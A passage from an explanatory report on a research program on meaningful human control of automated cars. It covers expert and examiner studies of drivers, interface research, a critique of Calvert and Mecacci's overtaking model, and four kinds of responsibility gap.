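The choice of people leaves room for manipulation, because adding a person to the table can raise the result but never lower it. A manufacturer filling in its own table could keep adding engineers until one scored 5 for understanding.

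Verhagen and colleagues discussed the cascade with five experts in an online focus group lasting about an hour and a half. Two came from computer science and one each from engineering, law and human factors. Most considered the cascade a valuable tool, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. They thought the scores for the separate aspects were more useful than the final score, because combining them removes information. All five had published on meaningful human control, so their approval does not show that a vehicle inspector could use the table consistently.

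Some of the experts thought the cascade misses parts of tracing, and one argued that adapting it to a specific context would help it capture the key ones. However, scores from different versions of the table are harder to compare. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) has since proposed a framework meant to apply to any kind of autonomous system.

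In their own version, Verhagen and colleagues rate a robot and its human operator separately on operational control and use the higher score, which removes the problem with driverless vehicles. They rate only the operator on the other aspects, so the table cannot combine different people's scores. The drawback is that this version leaves out designers, although one of the experts had pointed out that control can also come from how a designer builds the robot.

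They also replace some of the judgements with tests. To measure understanding, they propose pausing a simulated task at random moments, asking the operator about the robot's behaviour and counting the correct answers. For moral responsibility, they suggest an interview and a check of whether outcomes complied with ethical guidelines for firefighting.

Two imaginary operators show why they want to keep all the scores. One is overloaded with information and has critical scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0. The other is inexperienced and has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the worse final result, but may lack only the ability to interact with the robot. The inexperienced operator may be weak in understanding the robot, interacting with it and grasping their own responsibility. The overloaded operator could therefore be easier to help.

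*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) applied this evaluation method in a user study. The findings suggest that people take on more moral responsibility when a software agent explains the potential consequences. A person's score for moral responsibility may depend partly on how the machine communicates with them, so designers may be able to improve the score by changing that communication.

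### What an approval authority could do with the table

An authority such as the Dutch RDW has to decide whether a vehicle model may be sold and used, but the cascade has no pass mark. The dual-mode car's 2 out of 5 is therefore neither a pass nor a fail. All five experts in the focus group opposed setting a pass mark because they considered the scores subjective and thought designers should aim for the highest score they can get. Santoni de Sio and colleagues likewise hold that the theory cannot determine how much control makes a person a suitable target for moral responsibility.

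The score also applies to a particular situation, whereas type approval covers a whole model. The same dual-mode car would score better with an alert driver who had practised taking over. Before scoring a model that thousands of people will drive, the RDW would have to decide whether to assume a typical driver or the least capable one allowed on the road. It has limited influence over who is allowed to drive, because the CBR licenses drivers in the Netherlands.

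A high score also does not mean that a car drives well, because the cascade covers only tracing. A car could score 5 even though it hits crossing trucks, if its makers fully understand that it does not brake for them and accept responsibility for the consequences. An authority would need separate evidence that the car responds to the right reasons.

The table is more useful as a set of questions. For each task that the car leaves to a person, an authority could ask the manufacturer who performs it, how that person learns what the car can do, and whether they know what they will have to answer for. If the manufacturer can name nobody, the authority has learned something important without relying on the scores. The same assessors could also compare two versions of a car, such as one that alerts its driver two seconds before a handover and one that gives ten seconds' warning. Their scores would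 still be subjective, but the authority could use their reasons for any difference to decide what to test.

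## What the program learned about drivers (2018–2021)

To score how well a driver understands and can use an automated car, an assessor needs to know what the car requires of its driver and what people can manage. Marjan Hagenzieker led the program's research on these questions, and Daniël Heikoop carried out much of it. They began by counting the tasks drivers have to do at each level of automation, and also questioned a group of driving examiners. Master's students reviewed research on in-car interfaces and prepared a large simulator experiment, which the pandemic reduced to two tests with one participant each.

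### Counting what drivers have to do

In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (2019), Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues sorted driving tasks by the three kinds of behaviour that the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had distinguished. People carry out skill-based behaviour without thinking, as when an experienced driver changes gear. Rule-based behaviour involves recalling and applying a rule, such as who goes first at a junction. Knowledge-based behaviour involves reasoning out a response to an unfamiliar situation, such as a driver's first skid.

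The researchers then estimated how many behaviours of each kind a newly licensed European driver needs at each SAE level. For an ordinary car, they took 128 skills, such as checking the oil and merging into traffic, from European guidelines for assessing driving test candidates, and 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna convention. They found no existing list of knowledge-based behaviours, so they compiled 65, such as handling understeer and driving defensively, from advanced driving courses.

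For SAE levels 1 and 2, the researchers examined eight assistance systems on the market and worked out which tasks each takes over. Automatic emergency braking takes over a single skill, while adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, takes over several. For the higher levels, the researchers had little to rely on besides SAE's definitions and their own reasoning, and they marked many of these figures as uncertain.

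| Behaviours the driver needs | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 127–114 | 114 | 114–43 | 40–0 | 39–0 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 255–250 | 250 | 250–66 | 51–29 | 29–0 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 81–34 | 0 or more | Perhaps 0 |

The ranges reflect differences between systems. A level 3 car that drives itself only in traffic jams leaves its driver with as many tasks as a level 2 car, while one that drives itself almost anywhere leaves far fewer.

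At level 2, the driver needs 14 fewer skills and 4 fewer rules than in an ordinary car, but 16 more knowledge-based behaviours, such as keeping track of which tasks the car is doing and judging when it is safe to do something else. The total falls only from 447 to 445, so by this count the driver's job changes but hardly shrinks. Automation also starts with steering and speed, which most people handle well, and leaves them the harder work of supervising. Heikoop and colleagues would rather start with tasks people do badly, such as parallel parking, though they admit that such tasks tend to be hard to program as well.

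The largest mismatch appears at level 3, where drivers get little practice but must still take over when needed. In a level 3 car that worked almost everywhere, the driver would use as few as 43 of the 128 skills, such as checking the tyres and lights before setting off. But after a takeover request, the same driver would need all 128 to drive by hand. At level 2, only 14 skills go unused while the automation is on. At level 4, nearly all of them may go unused, but no one has to be ready to take over.

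Heikoop and colleagues expect drivers' unused skills to fade, leaving them to work out under pressure what they used to do automatically. They call the driver's role as a fallback misplaced and suggest that designers or control room operators may be better able to satisfy the tracing condition. They also argue that level 3 violates tracking, because the car requires more than the driver "can intend, let alone perform". However, a driver's ability to perform is a matter for tracing, and a car could follow its driver's plans while requiring too much of the driver in an emergency.

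The numbers are less exact than they look, because dividing "merging into traffic" into three skills would change the total. The framework also removes a rule from the driver's list once the car applies it, such as the rule about lane position, although a level 2 driver still has to notice when the car gets it wrong. Checking the oil counts as much as braking for a pedestrian, and Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that they did not weight the tasks or test the framework on drivers.

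The argument about level 3 depends on two further assumptions. One is that drivers lose skills they do not use. A year later, Heikoop and other members of the team wrote that researchers had warned of this for decades but that nobody had yet tested it for automated driving. The other is that the car drives itself nearly everywhere. The level 3 systems of the time worked only in narrow conditions such as traffic jams, so their owners would still have driven most trips by hand and kept their skills. The framework gives a good reason to worry about a level 3 car with a wide operational design domain, but it cannot show how many drivers would fail to take over.

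### Eleven driving examiners

On 11 September 2018, eleven Dutch driving examiners recruited by the licensing body CBR discussed automated driving with the researchers for about two hours. *A practitioner's View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) reports where the examiners agreed and disagreed.

All the examiners thought carmakers were introducing driver assistance badly, because buyers often do not know what their cars can do. Some drivers, for example, brake at the first beep of a parking sensor. The examiners did not blame the drivers, who had often received no instruction. They could not identify anyone in the development chain who was responsible for teaching them, and they did not consider it their own job either, since they do not train new drivers.

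The group's most useful finding for the theory is that the examiners knew of nobody whose task was to make sure level 2 drivers understand their cars. Tracing requires somebody who understands the car, and the level 2 driver needs that understanding most. However, examiners have only a partial view of what manufacturers and dealers do. Interviews at a few dealerships would have been a simple way to check the finding.

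The examiners also knew of drivers who had been surprised by their cars. For example, a driver who leaves the motorway in heavy traffic may forget that adaptive cruise control is on, and the car then speeds up on the exit ramp because there is no longer a car ahead. The examiners considered such surprises a serious safety problem and wanted assistance systems to be intuitive, easy and fun to use.

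The examiners were firmest about monitoring. Their work includes watching someone else drive and stepping in when necessary, which they described as very demanding and requiring extensive training. They did not believe everyone could learn it, so they urged designers not to make it a driver's task. Their experience is relevant because few other people supervise drivers for a living. It may even understate the problem, since a learner makes enough mistakes to keep an examiner alert, while a good automated car can go for hours without making one.

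The examiners also recommended abolishing SAE levels 3 and 4, which the paper describes as giving the driver a growing role as monitor. That description is wrong, because the scale requires constant monitoring at level 2 but not at levels 3 and 4. The examiners' objection to monitoring therefore applies to level 2, the kind of automation already on sale.

They disagreed about training. Some thought people could learn how an automated car behaves only by using it repeatedly, because they can't see how it makes decisions. Others wanted lessons that would teach drivers step by step to anticipate the car. They also disagreed about whether drivers who no longer steer and brake themselves would lose the ability to perform difficult manoeuvres.

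These are the opinions of eleven people on one evening. Heikoop and colleagues worked from minutes and the lead author's recollection, and they state that the conclusions are their own rather than the examiners'. They call the group representative of Dutch examiners, but a group of eleven volunteers is unlikely to be. They had also wanted people who teach driving every day, but examiners test drivers rather than teach them. Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) have since turned to driving instructors in *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies*.

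Dutch advice on training remains cautious. SWOV cites a 2020 analysis that concluded that special training for drivers of self-driving vehicles could be worthwhile but need not be part of ordinary lessons or licence requirements. It also cites research in which all the examiners wanted attention paid to the most common assistance systems. A later workshop paper, *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, lists gaps in drivers' understanding and training among the unsolved problems.

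### What researchers test in car interfaces

Drivers who aren't taught what their cars can do might learn some of it from the cars' displays, sounds and vibrations. *How Human-Machine Interaction keeps pace with Automated Vehicles* (Gürses, 2020), a master's thesis that Heikoop co-supervised, reviewed research on such interfaces. Gürses ran 280 Google Scholar searches, removed duplicates from the 15,455 results, and screened the rest by title, abstract and full text. This left 340 papers and patents, including 154 papers that reported 193 experiments with participants.

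The experiments concentrated on ordinary driving with warnings or other aids (73 experiments) and on level 3 (69). Visual interfaces were the most common, with 131 experiments, compared with 65 for sound and 19 for vibration. At level 3, 59 per cent of the experiments measured reaction time, but only 12 per cent asked participants about their awareness of the situation and 7 per cent about how understandable the interface was. Researchers mostly measured how fast people respond to a takeover request. Tracing also depends on whether drivers understand what the car is doing and why they need to take over, and a driver can grab the wheel within two seconds without understanding either.

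Only eight experiments, about 4 per cent, had a group of participants that resembled Dutch licence holders in both age and sex. Participants in simulators were 31 on average, whereas the median Dutch licence holder is in their forties. This limits what authorities can conclude from these studies about the people who will buy automated cars.

Gürses sorted the papers alone, so nobody checked the selection, and left out everything not in English. The review also records what researchers studied, not whether the interfaces worked. It cannot support the two conclusions Santoni de Sio and colleagues draw from it, that interface research is keeping up with the technology and that interfaces are still in their relative infancy. Gürses compared the number of papers per year with the popularity of Google searches for "self-driving car" and showed that scientific and public interest rose together,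 but more papers do not necessarily mean that drivers understand their cars better.

### Personality and two tests on one person

The examiners had doubted that everybody could learn to monitor a car, and the team wondered whether cars and training should adapt to the individual. It described personality using the standard "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Santoni de Sio and colleagues summarise two studies.

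The first study had 103 participants and used an algorithm that Heikoop and others had developed to divide people evenly over the five traits. Extraverted people tended to report more experience with automated driving, and the results gave some support to the stereotype of the rich, older man who loves technology. The other study was an online questionnaire, with 120 participants, about trust in automated cars. Women who scored high on conscientiousness or neuroticism reported high trust, but overall, trust was about equal across personalities.

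The finding about women is weak. If the 120 participants were split evenly by five traits and two sexes, they would form ten groups of 12, and one or two of those groups may stand out by chance. The synthesis reports a moderate correlation without giving its size. Both studies also rely on self-reports, and someone who reports trusting automated cars may still keep a foot ready to brake when riding in one.

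Santoni de Sio and colleagues present this work as a step towards testing the tracking condition, but a personality trait is not a reason in their sense. A driver's conscientiousness does not indicate where she wants to go or whether she is in a hurry. Personality could matter more for tracing, for instance if anxious drivers needed different warnings or more practice to take over safely.

The team wanted to use a simulator to study how personality affects drivers' workload and driving quality when a car hands back control. COVID-19 prevented them from bringing in a large group, so two master's students instead tested the experiment's design, with the researchers themselves as the only subjects. Ebbers (2020), in *Does personality affect responses to auditory take-over requests?*, used requests spoken by a woman's voice at three levels of urgency and varied the lane width to measure how far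 the car strayed sideways. Marfoglia (2020) studied the effort of taking over in *The influence of take-over requests on driver workload*, which its subtitle calls a "self-experiment".

According to the synthesis, the trials showed that variation in the time between heartbeats was a useful measure of changes in workload during a takeover, and that the levels of urgency were distinct enough to test separately. They also showed that lane keeping improved with practice over 81 repetitions. This matters for the design of a larger study because later takeovers would look better than earlier ones regardless of the warning.

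These trials were sensible rehearsals. The team could learn nothing from them about the effects of personality, because there was only one driver, and little about surprise, because people who design a test know what is coming. Without the large experiment, the team had no measurements of how a group of drivers takes back control. Its own research therefore cannot establish how often people fail to do so, how badly they fail, or which people need help. The evidence that monitoring tires people and that takeovers can be slow comes from other researchers, whom the team cites.

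### When drivers do not do what they intend

Santoni de Sio and colleagues also report, as a preliminary result, that drivers' intentions "do not necessarily add up to their actual behaviour". They cite a 2021 thesis by A. Struik at Utrecht University but do not say how many drivers took part or how large the mismatch was. The claim is modest and plausible, since road safety researchers had long known that drivers' attitudes to speeding do not match their speeds, a mismatch that Fleiter and Watson called "the speed paradox" in 2005.

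The tracking condition requires a car to respond to its driver's reasons, so the car needs evidence of what they are. The two obvious sources are what drivers say and what they do, and these can conflict. For example, a driver may say that she likes to stay three seconds behind the car in front, but stay only two seconds behind whenever she drives by hand. Which distance the car should keep when it takes over depends on why she follows more closely than she said.

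| Why she follows at two seconds | What this suggests for the car |
|---|---|
| She does not notice how close she is | Keep three seconds, as she intends |
| She has changed her mind | Keep two seconds, if that is safe and legal |
| She told the researchers what she thought they wanted to hear | Rely on her driving more than on her answer |
| She means to keep her distance but gets impatient | Choose between two reasons that are both hers |

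Her driving looks the same in all four cases, so researchers who record only intentions and behaviour cannot tell them apart. In the last case, the two rules that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed would give her plan priority over her impatience, because the plan is more distal. But the car can apply those rules only if it has already identified her plan.

The car doesn't always need to know what the driver wants. If a two-second gap is too short on a wet road, the car should keep a three-second gap regardless of what she says or does. On Veluwenkamp's view, the facts about braking distance are the reason that the car's behavior should track. The car still needs to know what she wants when several choices are safe and legal, such as whether to overtake a slow lorry or take the scenic route home.

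Santoni de Sio and colleagues draw a more sceptical lesson and ask why automated cars should meet the tracking condition if human drivers do not. One answer is that the condition has always allowed an imperfect match. Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness to reasons, and a driver who usually acts on her plans meets that standard. Another is the team's earlier point that more automation can serve people's plans better, as when a car keeps the distance a driver intended when she is too tired to notice it.

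To find out which case applies, researchers would have to ask drivers about their plans before a trip, record the trip, and then review with them where they departed from those plans. Drivers may still excuse some lapses as changes of mind, but they could identify others as mistakes. A car could also detect when a driver keeps choosing a shorter distance than the one she set, and offer to change the setting at the next stop, but it cannot consult her this way about whether to brake.

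## A mathematical model of overtaking a cyclist (2020)

An automated car cannot consult its driver before every manoeuvre, so its designers have to build people's reasons into the software beforehand. In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) tried to write such reasons as formulas. They gave tracking and tracing numerical scores and added them to measure meaningful human control. They then simulated a car that uses the parts of this measure to decide when to overtake a cyclist.

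Calvert and Mecacci chose a city street because motorways have few conflicts between road users and no cyclists or pedestrians. They first charted what the tracking and tracing conditions involve. The tracking chart covers everyone whose reasons may count, from the driver to society, in the order of the scale that Mecacci had developed with Santoni de Sio. The tracing chart separates moral awareness from knowledge and capacity, with knowledge coming from driving lessons, the car's manual and experience on the road. They thought it unfeasible to turn all of this into formulas, so they modelled a single manoeuvre and left out laws, norms and society's values as too complex.

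### The scene

An SAE level 4 car approaches a cyclist from behind on a two-way street with just enough room to pass. The cyclist rides at a steady 4 metres per second (14 km/h), and the car's desired speed is 12 metres per second (43 km/h). Calvert and Mecacci treat the car and the cyclist as points and subtract their widths from the lane, which leaves a strip of 1.2 metres between the kerb and the centre line. The cyclist normally rides 0.5 metres from the kerb, so the remaining 0.7 metres must cover both the car's gap to the cyclist and its gap to the centre line. The formulas include the distance to the centre line but no oncoming vehicles.

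The cyclist sways, which makes overtaking difficult. The movement follows a sine wave of up to 60 centimetres to either side, plus a random shift of up to 20 centimetres. Taken literally, these numbers would put the cyclist slightly beyond both edges of the strip. The rider is very unsteady, and the car cannot fully predict the movement.

Once the car decides to overtake, it completes the manoeuvre without checking again whether there is still room. It has to gain 12 metres on the cyclist, made up of a following distance of 5 metres, a car length of 5 metres and a buffer of 2 metres. At 12 metres per second it gains 8 metres every second, so the pass takes 1.5 seconds. If the cyclist sways into the car's path during that time, the distance between them falls to zero and the car records a "bad experience". Calvert and Mecacci note that this would be a collision if the car did nothing to avoid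 it.

The simulation consists of 200 such encounters. Each lasts up to 60 seconds and runs in steps of a tenth of a second. The car keeps what it has recorded for use in later encounters.

### The parts of the control score

Three equations give the overall structure:

Control = Tracking + Tracing

Tracking = Safety + Trip time

Tracing = Knowledge × Capacity

None of these quantities has a unit. Safety stands for a general moral intention not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe. Its value depends on the gap between car and cyclist (g₁), the gap between car and centre line (g₂) and the car's speed (v):

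Safety = [log(a₁ × g₁ / v) + log(a₂ × g₂ / v)] / b

Here a₁ and a₂ are both 1, and b is 5. Calvert and Mecacci replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. They use logarithms because an extra ten centimetres matters far more when the car is almost touching the cyclist than when it is far away.

Trip time stands for the driver's intention to finish the journey quickly. Its value depends on the time needed to get past the cyclist (T) and on how far the car's speed is from the desired speed (v₀):

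Trip time = c₁ / ᶜ√T + (1 − c₁) × (v₀ − |v − v₀|) / v₀

With c at 3 and c₁ at 0.8, the first part uses the cube root of the time and has four fifths of the weight. A car travelling at its desired speed scores 1 when T is 1, 0.6 when T is 8 and 0.4 when T is 64. Calvert and Mecacci do not specify whether T is in seconds or tenths of a second. Either way, the value drops quickly at first and then levels off, and it stays above 0.2 as long as the car keeps to its desired speed.

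Knowledge grows with the number of encounters (k):

Knowledge = d₁ + (1 − d₁) × (1 − 1/kʰ)

The starting level d₁ is 0.4, and the exponent h determines how fast knowledge rises towards 1. At the first encounter, 1/kʰ is 1 for any h, so knowledge is 0.4. Calvert and Mecacci give no value for h, although it affects knowledge at every later encounter. By the tenth, knowledge would reach 0.94 if h were 1, but only 0.81 if h were 0.5.

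Capacity depends on how many encounters have gone badly (B):

Capacity = d₂ + (1 − d₂) × min(1 − q × B/k, 1)

With the published values of 0.5 for d₂ and 2 for q, the formula reduces to 1 − B/k, the share of encounters that did not go badly. A car with no bad encounters has a capacity of 1, and a car that came into conflict with the cyclist in one encounter out of ten has a capacity of 0.9. Capacity can fall below d₂, which Calvert and Mecacci describe as the base level of capability. A car whose encounters all went badly would score 0.

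### When the car overtakes

The car does not use the total control score to decide whether to go. It overtakes as soon as the following condition holds:

2 × Knowledge × Capacity × Safety > Trip time

The left side is the safety of passing now, reduced if the car has little experience or a poor record. The right side is how well the car is still serving the driver's wish for a quick trip. This value falls while the car waits behind the cyclist, so the condition becomes easier to meet. Knowledge and capacity stay the same during an encounter. In a typical encounter, the car follows the cyclist until the right side has dropped far enough and the cyclist happens to sway towards the kerb, leaving a wider gap.

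On its first encounter, a car has a knowledge value of 0.4. With a capacity of 1, the left side of the rule is 0.8 times the safety value, so the car overtakes when the safety value exceeds 1.25 times the trip-time value. After many encounters without a bad experience, knowledge is close to 1 and the left side is almost twice the safety value, so the car overtakes when the safety value exceeds about half the trip-time value.

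| T | Trip-time value at the desired speed | Safety needed at the first encounter | Safety needed when knowledge is near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 (impossible, as the maximum is 1) | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The longer the car waits, the lower the safety value it requires before overtaking, much as an impatient driver takes more risk. The required value also falls with experience. For the same delay, a car with a clean record eventually accepts a value two and a half times lower than it required at the start.

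Part of this leniency comes from the 2 at the beginning of the rule. Calvert and Mecacci first state the rule without the 2, then add it to balance the terms, and say it has no physical meaning. But it halves the safety the car needs before it pulls out.

Knowledge in the model is only a count of past encounters, so it rises even though the simulated car learns nothing from them. The car is no more skilled on its two-hundredth pass than on its first, and no better at predicting the cyclist's swaying. Letting experience count is reasonable for human drivers. Skilled drivers can safely use gaps that a learner should refuse, because they judge distances better and react sooner if something goes wrong.

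A bad record does not correct this enough. If an experienced car has come into conflict with the cyclist in half its encounters, its capacity is 0.5 and its knowledge is near 1, so it overtakes when safety exceeds the trip-time value. A new car with a clean record overtakes only when safety exceeds 1.25 times that value. The experienced car becomes more cautious than the new one only when more than 60 per cent of its encounters have ended in conflict.

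### Two hundred encounters

The car has one other way to learn. While it waits, it looks for the distance and speed that would give the highest tracking score. The program then adds a one-centimetre correction to the distance for each bad experience the car has recorded. Ten bad experiences add ten centimetres, which is substantial when there is only 0.7 metres to share.

Calvert and Mecacci report that bad experiences became rarer as the encounters went on, while the control score tended to rise. They attribute the rise to improvements in safety, trip time, and the car's combined knowledge and capacity. Speed hardly mattered because the car kept to its desired 12 metres per second throughout. It never slowed down to pass more safely, even though speed appears in both formulas for tracking.

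The paper is inconsistent about travel time. According to the results, an experienced car passes the cyclist sooner, but according to the discussion, travel time increased. The second statement must be a slip, because the same sentence attributes a higher control score to the change in travel time, and under the paper's formula only a shorter time can raise the score. The overtaking rule also suggests a shorter wait, since an experienced car accepts less safety.

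The fall in bad experiences is the more interesting result because two parts of the model have opposite effects. Growing knowledge makes the car pull out at lower safety values, while the centimetre corrections and the loss of capacity make it more careful. In this simulation, the corrections and the loss of capacity evidently had the larger effect. Measuring how much each part contributed would require running the model again with knowledge fixed at 0.4. If bad experiences then fell faster, that would show that growing knowledge had slowed the fall.

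The rise in the control score is less informative, because the formulas produce some of it automatically. Knowledge rises from 0.4 towards 1 however the car drives. For a car with a clean record, this alone can raise the score by as much as 0.6, out of a maximum of about 3. A car that drove the same way at every encounter and never had a conflict would still appear to come under increasing human control.

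The safety formula also has a problem. With a₁ and a₂ at 1, each logarithm is positive only if the gap in metres is larger than the speed in metres per second. The car passes at 12 metres per second through a strip 1.2 metres wide, so both logarithms are negative and the safety value is always 0. The trip-time value is always above 0, so the condition for overtaking could never hold and the car would follow the cyclist until the minute was up.

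The simulated car did overtake, so the program must have used different units, different values or a different formula. If it measured the gaps in centimetres, for example, a car midway between the cyclist and the centre line, with 35 centimetres on either side, would get a plausible safety value of 0.43, using natural logarithms. The discrepancy may be only an error in the write-up, but together with the missing value of h it prevents other researchers from reproducing the simulation from the published description.

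The way the car learns also raises a concern from Santoni de Sio's white paper, where he objected to letting automated cars learn from their mistakes on public roads. The car in this model becomes more careful only after a cyclist has ended up in its path. That is harmless in a simulation, and a manufacturer could let the software learn there before selling the car. But the simulated cyclist would then have to sway as real cyclists do, and Calvert and Mecacci chose the swaying only to resemble unpredictable riding and did not fit it to measurements.

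### Adding up two necessary conditions

The first formula departs from the theory of meaningful human control that the formulas are meant to translate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven made tracking and tracing separate necessary conditions, but the formula adds their scores, so a high score on one can make up for a zero on the other.

A car with a perfect tracking score of 2 and a tracing score of 0 gets the same total, 2, as a car that scores 1 on both, although according to the theory the first car is not under meaningful human control at all. Tracking also has twice the influence of tracing, because the tracking score is the sum of two values that can each reach about 1, while the tracing score is the product of two such values and cannot exceed 1.

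Calvert and Mecacci could have solved this with a method they already used. They multiply knowledge by capacity because they consider neither useful without the other. Someone who cannot move or give instructions gains nothing from knowing how to drive. The same argument applies to tracking and tracing. Halving the tracking score, so that it also runs from 0 to 1, and multiplying it by tracing gives the first car 0 and the second 0.5. Taking the lower of the two scores, as both authors had already done in the evaluation cascade, gives the same results.

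The overtaking rule comes closer to the theory than the control score does. It multiplies safety by tracing, so a car with no tracing would never overtake. But the rule also accepts a smaller margin when tracing is higher, which is not tracing's role in the theory. Replacing the car's knowledge with a real person's understanding would not fix this, because the car could then pass closer to the cyclist the better an engineer understood it. People may reasonably allow a machine they understand to do more on its own, but the cyclist needs the same amount of room however well they understand it.

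### Whose knowledge and whose reasons

The theory requires a person to understand the system, but the knowledge that grows in this model belongs to the car. Calvert and Mecacci refer to the knowledge and capacity of the "vehicle/driver", and their chart of tracing covers people, who learn from lessons and manuals. In the simulation, a level 4 car makes every decision and keeps the record, and no person learns anything during the 200 encounters.

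This loose wording matters because a car can gain experience while people's understanding of it declines. If Matthias was right that nobody can predict a machine that keeps learning, the tracing score should tend to fall as the car learns, but in this formula it tends to rise. The simulated car is a weak example of Matthias's problem, since an engineer can easily follow a correction of one centimetre per conflict. A car that used a neural network to learn how to overtake would be a better example, and the knowledge formula would treat it the same way.

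Calvert separated the two kinds of learning in his 2025 framework for autonomous systems in general. In it, tracing requires people who are knowledgeable and able to act. He lists a machine's learning under another principle, "proximal updating", which also covers people who improve through training or experience. He writes that when a car learns, one can assume that it gets better at adhering to human reasons. Its learning would then contribute to tracking, where it fits more naturally, although the assumption needs testing for each car.

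The model leaves out the other half of tracing, moral awareness, because Calvert and Mecacci assume that the driver or the designers are aware of their moral role. This simplifies the mathematics but removes a main concern of the theory. In the team's analysis of the Tesla and Uber crashes, published earlier the same year, both had argued that the makers failed on this point. A car would get the same score in the model whether or not its maker accepted responsibility for it.

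Tracking has a related weakness. Of the model's two reasons, only the driver's wish to arrive soon belongs to a particular person. Calvert and Mecacci assume the driver has this wish, although some drivers would rather stay behind a swaying cyclist than squeeze past. The model includes the cyclist's position and speed but none of the cyclist's reasons, apart from a share in the general concern for safety. A later model, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), gives the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker separate scores.

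Experts interviewed about a similar situation for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) gave more reasons than these two. Those who expected an automated car to overtake a cyclist often mentioned efficiency, but also whether the law allowed it and whether the driver might take over and overtake manually. The only expert who explicitly said the car should stay behind the cyclist was also the only one with a background in automated vehicle law. The model has no term for the law, so it could not represent this expert's view if that view rested on a legal rule.

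Even with only two reasons, adding their values is questionable. A quick but dangerous pass, with a safety value of 0.2 and a trip-time value of 1, gets the same tracking score as a slow and safe one with values of 0.8 and 0.4. Adding the values treats the driver's time and the cyclist's safety as measurable on a common scale, so that a gain in one can cancel a loss in the other. Kozlovski points out that people can often compare things without such a scale. An immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas, even though justice has no unit of measurement. Similarly, we can see that passing ten centimetres from a cyclist is worse than arriving ten seconds late without converting centimetres into seconds.

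The formula makes little use of the scale of reasons, as Calvert and Mecacci's own labels show. They call safety a tactical reason and trip time a strategic one, so trip time is the more distal reason. Under the priority rules that Mecacci had proposed with Santoni de Sio, the more distal reason prevails in a conflict, so the driver's hurry would override the cyclist's safety. Calvert and Mecacci can't have wanted this, and the scale places the protection of life at its distal end. The reason for keeping a safe distance is therefore not tactical, even if keeping that distance is a tactical matter. The formula avoids the absurd result only because it adds the reasons together without regard to their order.

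### A demonstration with arbitrary choices

Calvert and Mecacci anticipate much of this criticism. They call their use of a sum and equal weights arbitrary, and write that there is "no evidence to indicate for or against this assumption". They started from arbitrary parameter values and adjusted them until the model was stable. They present the case as a demonstration of the approach, ask readers not to over-analyse its absolute values, and invite other scholars to propose formulas with stronger foundations.

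Given these admissions, the parameter values are acceptable, because a starting level of 0.4 for knowledge doesn't have to be right if it only illustrates how the formula works. The admissions don't justify adding tracking to tracing, however. There may be no empirical evidence against doing so, but the theory the formula is meant to express rules it out, whatever the parameter values.

The two authors make stronger claims elsewhere in the article. They write in the abstract that the case "shows the validity of the developed approach", and in the discussion that it successfully showed how the concept can lead to a system that fulfils human reasons better. The simulation does show that a program can include a moral concern and a driver's wish as terms and make a car balance them. But engineers who design automated cars already weigh safety against delay, so this alone does not require the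 theory of meaningful human control. The theory's contribution to the car's decision is the tracing factor, which makes the car accept less safety with experience.

Their more cautious view of measurement is easier to accept. They hold that control has no theoretical maximum and that a score makes most sense in comparisons, such as between the same system at two points in time. A comparative score can be useful even if its absolute value means nothing, but it has to change in the same direction as control. This score can rise while people's understanding of the car stays the same or declines.

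Calvert and Mecacci did not compare their car with one that uses an ordinary method of control. They considered such a comparison invalid because important ethical risks may be impossible to quantify. This objection is strange, because their own model quantifies two human reasons. Conflicts with the cyclist and seconds of delay are also easy to count for any car. One could run the same 200 encounters with a car that weighs safety against trip time but has no tracing factor, and see which car has fewer conflicts with the cyclist for the same average delay.

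## Mixed city traffic, pods and the kinds of responsibility gap (2021–2022)

The overtaking model was limited to one car and one cyclist on an otherwise empty street. The program's closing theoretical work dealt with busier streets and with what people mean when they say that nobody is responsible for a crash. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argued that this complaint covers four different failures.

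### Four gaps in one crash

Suppose that a town runs a driverless shuttle between its station and its hospital. One wet evening, the shuttle turns across a cycle path and breaks a cyclist's leg. The supplier had recently updated the software with data from shuttles in other towns, and the vehicle authority had accepted the update. A supervisor in a control room was watching six shuttles at once. The crash could involve all four gaps:

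| Form of responsibility | What it asks of people | The gap in this crash |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | To take the blame for wrongdoing that they intended, foresaw or could have controlled | The engineers could not foresee the turn and the supervisor had one second to stop it, so each has a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | To explain their actions and reasons to others | The cyclist asks the supervisor why the shuttle turned, and the supervisor has no idea |
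| Public accountability | As officials, to explain their decisions to a public forum | The town council asks its transport officer why the shuttle gives cyclists so little room, but the supplier chose that setting and keeps it secret |
| Active responsibility | To prevent harm and promote shared goals | The supplier's manager never asked how the shuttle treats cyclists, because she sincerely thinks that is the regulator's job |

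Moral accountability does not have to involve blame, since the cyclist may only want to understand what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci value it partly because people who expect to have to explain their actions think harder about how their work affects others.

Matthias had attributed the responsibility gap to machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think learning only aggravates an older problem. When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to blame any one of them, as happens in large bureaucracies without any AI. The gap in public accountability arises instead because programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies, now make decisions that officials once made face to face with citizens, so the transport officer could be left without an answer even if the shuttle's software never learned anything.

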